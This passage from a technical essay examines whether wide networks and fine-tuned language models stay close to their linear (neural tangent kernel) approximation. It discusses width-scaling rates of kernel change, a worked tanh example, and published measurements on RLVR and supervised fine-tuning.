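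If the change follows $C m^{-a}$, where $m$ is the width, its logarithm is $\log C - a \log m$, so the points fall on a straight line with slope $-a$ on a log-log plot. The constant $C$, which the theorems estimate poorly, only shifts the line up or down. If the line flattens at large widths, something does not average away, such as a nonlinear output or a bottleneck.

The range of widths matters more than the number of points. Doubling the width reduces the change by 29% if the slope is $-1/2$ and by 50% if it is $-1$, and variation between random initialisations can easily obscure that difference. Over a factor of 64 in width, the reductions are 8-fold and 64-fold. Everything else has to stay fixed, including the data and the stopping rule, except that the learning rate has to shrink in proportion to $1/m$ if the network does not use the NTK parameterisation. Every in-degree also has to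 grow, which for a transformer probably means adding heads as well as enlarging the embedding.

The change in individual weights is the easiest thing to measure but the least useful. Liu and colleagues showed that it vanishes with width even though the weight vector as a whole still moves. Dividing each layer's change by the initial length of its weight vector doesn't help. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, this relative change fell with width $n$ as $1/\sqrt n$ in the first and last layers and as $1/n$ in the middle layers. The middle layers have about $n^2$ weights instead of about $n$, so the same distance is a smaller fraction of their initial length. Their smaller relative change therefore doesn't show that they were more linear.

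A 1% change in a large matrix can greatly change its output for some inputs. Take a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of random weights that roughly preserves the length of its input. Its Frobenius norm is 64, so a 1% change has norm 0.64. If the whole change acts on a single input direction, it shifts the output for an input along that direction by 64% of the input's length.

### One over the square root of the width, or one over the width?

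Zhu and colleagues prove that the Hessian norm in a fixed ball is at most of order $1/\sqrt m$, up to logarithms, which limits the kernel's change there to the same order. Some measured kernels change much less. Lee and colleagues trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 images of handwritten digits for 131,072 steps and compared the kernel matrix before and after. The relative change stayed below a line proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ and scaled more like $1/n$.

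The two-layer tanh network shows how both rates can be right. For an input of 1 and fixed output weights $v_i = \pm 1$, the kernel is

$$K = \frac1m \sum_{i=1}^m \sigma'(w_i)^2,$$

and if the weights move by $\delta_i$, it changes to first order by

$$\frac2m \sum_{i=1}^m \sigma'(w_i)\, \sigma''(w_i)\, \delta_i.$$

The bound has to cover every move of length 1, including one where the sign of each $\delta_i$ makes every term positive. The sum is then as large as $0.74/\sqrt m$. With 10,000 neurons, that is 0.0074, or 1.6% of the kernel.

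To raise the output, training instead moves each weight in proportion to $v_i\, \sigma'(w_i)$. The signs $v_i$ are random and don't affect the kernel, so the first-order terms in the kernel's change mostly cancel, leaving about $0.8/m$. The second-order terms don't cancel, but each contains $\delta_i^2$, which is of order $1/m$, and their sum is also about $0.8/m$ in size. For the same 10,000 neurons and the same distance, the kernel changes by about 0.0001, or 0.02%.

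The bound on the Hessian is therefore tight in this network. The Hessian norm is of order $1/\sqrt m$, and the kernel changes at that rate in some directions, but gradient descent does not follow them. In a width sweep, we should expect a slope of about $-1/2$ for the Hessian norm and between $-1/2$ and $-1$ for the kernel change, so a kernel slope of $-1$ is not evidence that the Hessian norm falls as $1/m$.

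Two theoretical papers from 2019 support the faster rate, for slightly different quantities. Dyer and Gur-Ari, in *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams*, derived a change of order $1/n$ in the kernel, averaged over random starting weights. Their general argument depends on a conjecture that they proved only in special cases. Huang and Yau, in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*, bounded how fast the kernel of a single network changes under gradient flow. Their rate is $1/m$ up to logarithms, for fully connected networks with smooth activations, and the bound weakens as training goes on. Neither result concerns the largest Hessian norm in a ball.

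The faster rate isn't universal, since the kernel change in the sparse DenseNet experiment followed $1/\sqrt m$. That experiment used a different architecture and different data, and its widths started at 2, so we can't tell which of these caused the slower rate.

### Practical networks trained from scratch

In *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020), Fort and colleagues measured the kernels of ordinary image classifiers during standard training and found large changes. The kernel changed rapidly in the first two or three epochs and then at a roughly steady speed. Within three or four epochs, it outperformed the starting kernel by a factor of about three. The kernel taken 15% to 45% of the way through training did as well as the fully trained network. A linear approximation around those later weights can therefore be good even though the approximation around the starting weights is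 poor.

In *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023) tested the theory's predictions. If practical networks behaved like kernel methods, they should train faster with certain optimisers, estimate their own uncertainty reliably, and forget less when they learn tasks in sequence. Wide synthetic networks show these benefits, but wide architectures of the kind used in practice did not behave as the theory predicts.

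In 2025, Yu and colleagues saw the kernel drift under cross-entropy, and St-Arnaud and colleagues measured movement in the hidden layers. Both results suggest a departure from linearity.

### Fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning may not move the weights far, because a pretrained model already does most of what the task requires. If the model then behaves almost linearly, the cause is the distance factor in the lazy-training criterion, not large in-degree, and the near-linearity is not guaranteed to last if training continues.

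Researchers often assume that a network is linear without measuring it. For example, Phan, Cha and colleagues (2025) state in *Toward a Holistic Approach to Continual Model Merging* that fine-tuning stays largely in the linear regime because the weights change little. Their own results give some reason to doubt this, because averaging the weights of two models works better when they train the linearised model instead of using ordinary fine-tuning. If ordinary fine-tuning were already linear, this change would make no difference.

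The strongest evidence for near-linearity comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model generates answers and a program rewards the correct ones. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) took publicly released models and put their trained weights into the linear approximation around the base model. It then compared the resulting next-token probabilities with those of the trained models, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

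| Fine-tuned model | Training | Divergence from linear approximation | Weights left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 0.06 | 53.8% |
| DeepCoder-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 0.125 | 45.5% |
| GT-Qwen3-8B | Reinforcement learning | 0.042 | 79.9% |
| Polaris-4B | Reinforcement learning | 0.052 | 79.3% |
| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Supervised | 12.73 | 2.8% |
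| Klear-Reasoner-8B | Supervised | 17.95 | 69.5% |

A divergence of 0.05 means that the linear approximation gives the model's tokens about 5% too little probability on geometric average. At 12.73, the probability is too low by a factor of more than 300,000, and the approximation is worthless. The last column gives another reason not to judge linearity from individual weights. More weights stayed unchanged in Klear-Reasoner than in either DeepScaleR or DeepCoder, but its linear approximation is the worst of all.

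The contrast is striking, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning itself is more linear. Klear-Reasoner and GT-Qwen3-8B start from the same base model, but their training data differed, and the supervised models may have moved much further from it. The table also omits the most important baseline, the divergence between each fine-tuned model and its base model. If that is also about 0.05, the linear approximation explains very little.

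Nguyen and colleagues also computed tangent kernels for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 256 examples, using the weights of its feedforward layers. The relative changes in the kernel were concentrated near zero after reinforcement learning but spread widely after supervised training. In another experiment, they pretrained small networks on handwritten digits, with some digits much rarer than others, and then continued with reinforcement learning. The more uneven the pretraining data, the less the starting kernel aligned with the labels of the rare digits and the longer the networks took to learn them, as expected if the kernel stayed fixed.

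When they trained the language model on hard mathematics problems for up to 2,048 steps, the linear approximation began to break down, and the model gradually lost the ability to solve easier problems. We should expect this if the model was nearly linear only because its weights had not yet moved far.

*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that token log-probabilities change almost linearly with the number of training steps, with $R^2$ values near 0.8. This is linearity in time, which is different from linearity in the weights. A model that is exactly linear in its weights usually follows a curve in time. For example, its errors decay exponentially under squared loss. Since the weights also moved in nearly straight lines, the result suggests that the outputs are roughly linear along one line in weight space, but it is not evidence of linearity in other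 directions.

Two studies of fine-tuning on ordinary tasks use cosine similarity. In one, Wang and colleagues trained low-rank adapters for Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to judge the sentiment of financial text. The kernel changed during training, but its cosine similarity with the starting kernel stayed above 0.99. They argue that this is enough for their purposes, because a kernel that changes only in scale affects the speed of training but not its path. That is correct for gradient flow, but when the cosine is 0.99, their theorem allows for an error of about 14% of the kernel's size, which agrees with the table above.

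Kowsher and Chen (2026), in *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B and found that every group of weights changed by less than 1.1% on average. They rightly call this only indirect evidence, and they also compared the kernels before and after training. The cosine similarity between the two kernels was 0.95 to 0.99 on yes-or-no questions and 0.92 to 0.97 on science questions. On the science questions, nearly all the change came in the first of four epochs.

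These kernels are inner products of hidden states, not of weight gradients, so they show how far the model's features moved but only part of what the tangent kernel would show. A cosine of 0.92 also implies a change of at least 39%. Kowsher and Chen also found that a few eigenvectors dominate the kernels at single positions, and in that case the cosine can stay high even when the kernel changes a lot. Their conclusion is suitably modest. They use the kernel to predict which token positions are worth training on, and do not claim that it describes fine-tuning exactly.

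Rahimi Afzal and colleagues tested the distance explanation more directly. They trained low-rank adapters for RoBERTa-base with a penalty for moving away from the starting weights, varied the penalty's strength, and measured how much the fine-tuned model's outputs differed from those of its linearised version.

| Task | Penalty | Distance moved | Output gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical acceptability | 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6% |
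| | 1 | 0.61 | 1.27 | 80.2% |
| | 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7% |
| Film review sentiment | 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |
| | 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| | 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |

They conclude that a stronger penalty brings the two models closer. This is broadly true, but the effect is much weaker than the Taylor remainder would suggest. On the second task, the strongest penalty reduced the distance the weights moved by a factor of 8.6. A quadratic remainder would then fall by a factor of about 74, but the gap between the models fell by only 39%. With no penalty, the weights moved further than with a penalty of 0.1, yet the gap was smaller. The gap evidently depends on more than distance. The two models may have taken different paths under AdamW, the adaptive optimiser used in these experiments, or the curvature may differ a good deal between directions.

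A better way to tell the two causes apart is to compare the model with its linear approximation at and beyond the point where training stopped. The comparison is made at $w_0 + s\Delta$ for $s = 1, 2, 4$ and so on, where $\Delta$ is the total change in the weights. The one-weight model $w + \tfrac12 w^2$, with its output multiplied by 100, stops at $w \approx 0.01$, where it differs from the linear prediction by 0.5%. At $s = 10$ the difference is 5%. For the tanh network with 10,000 neurons, the difference is still below 1% when the weights move ten times as far as they do to correct an output error of 1. In a language model this test takes only a few extra evaluations, and it would show how much further the model could train before the linear approximation failed.
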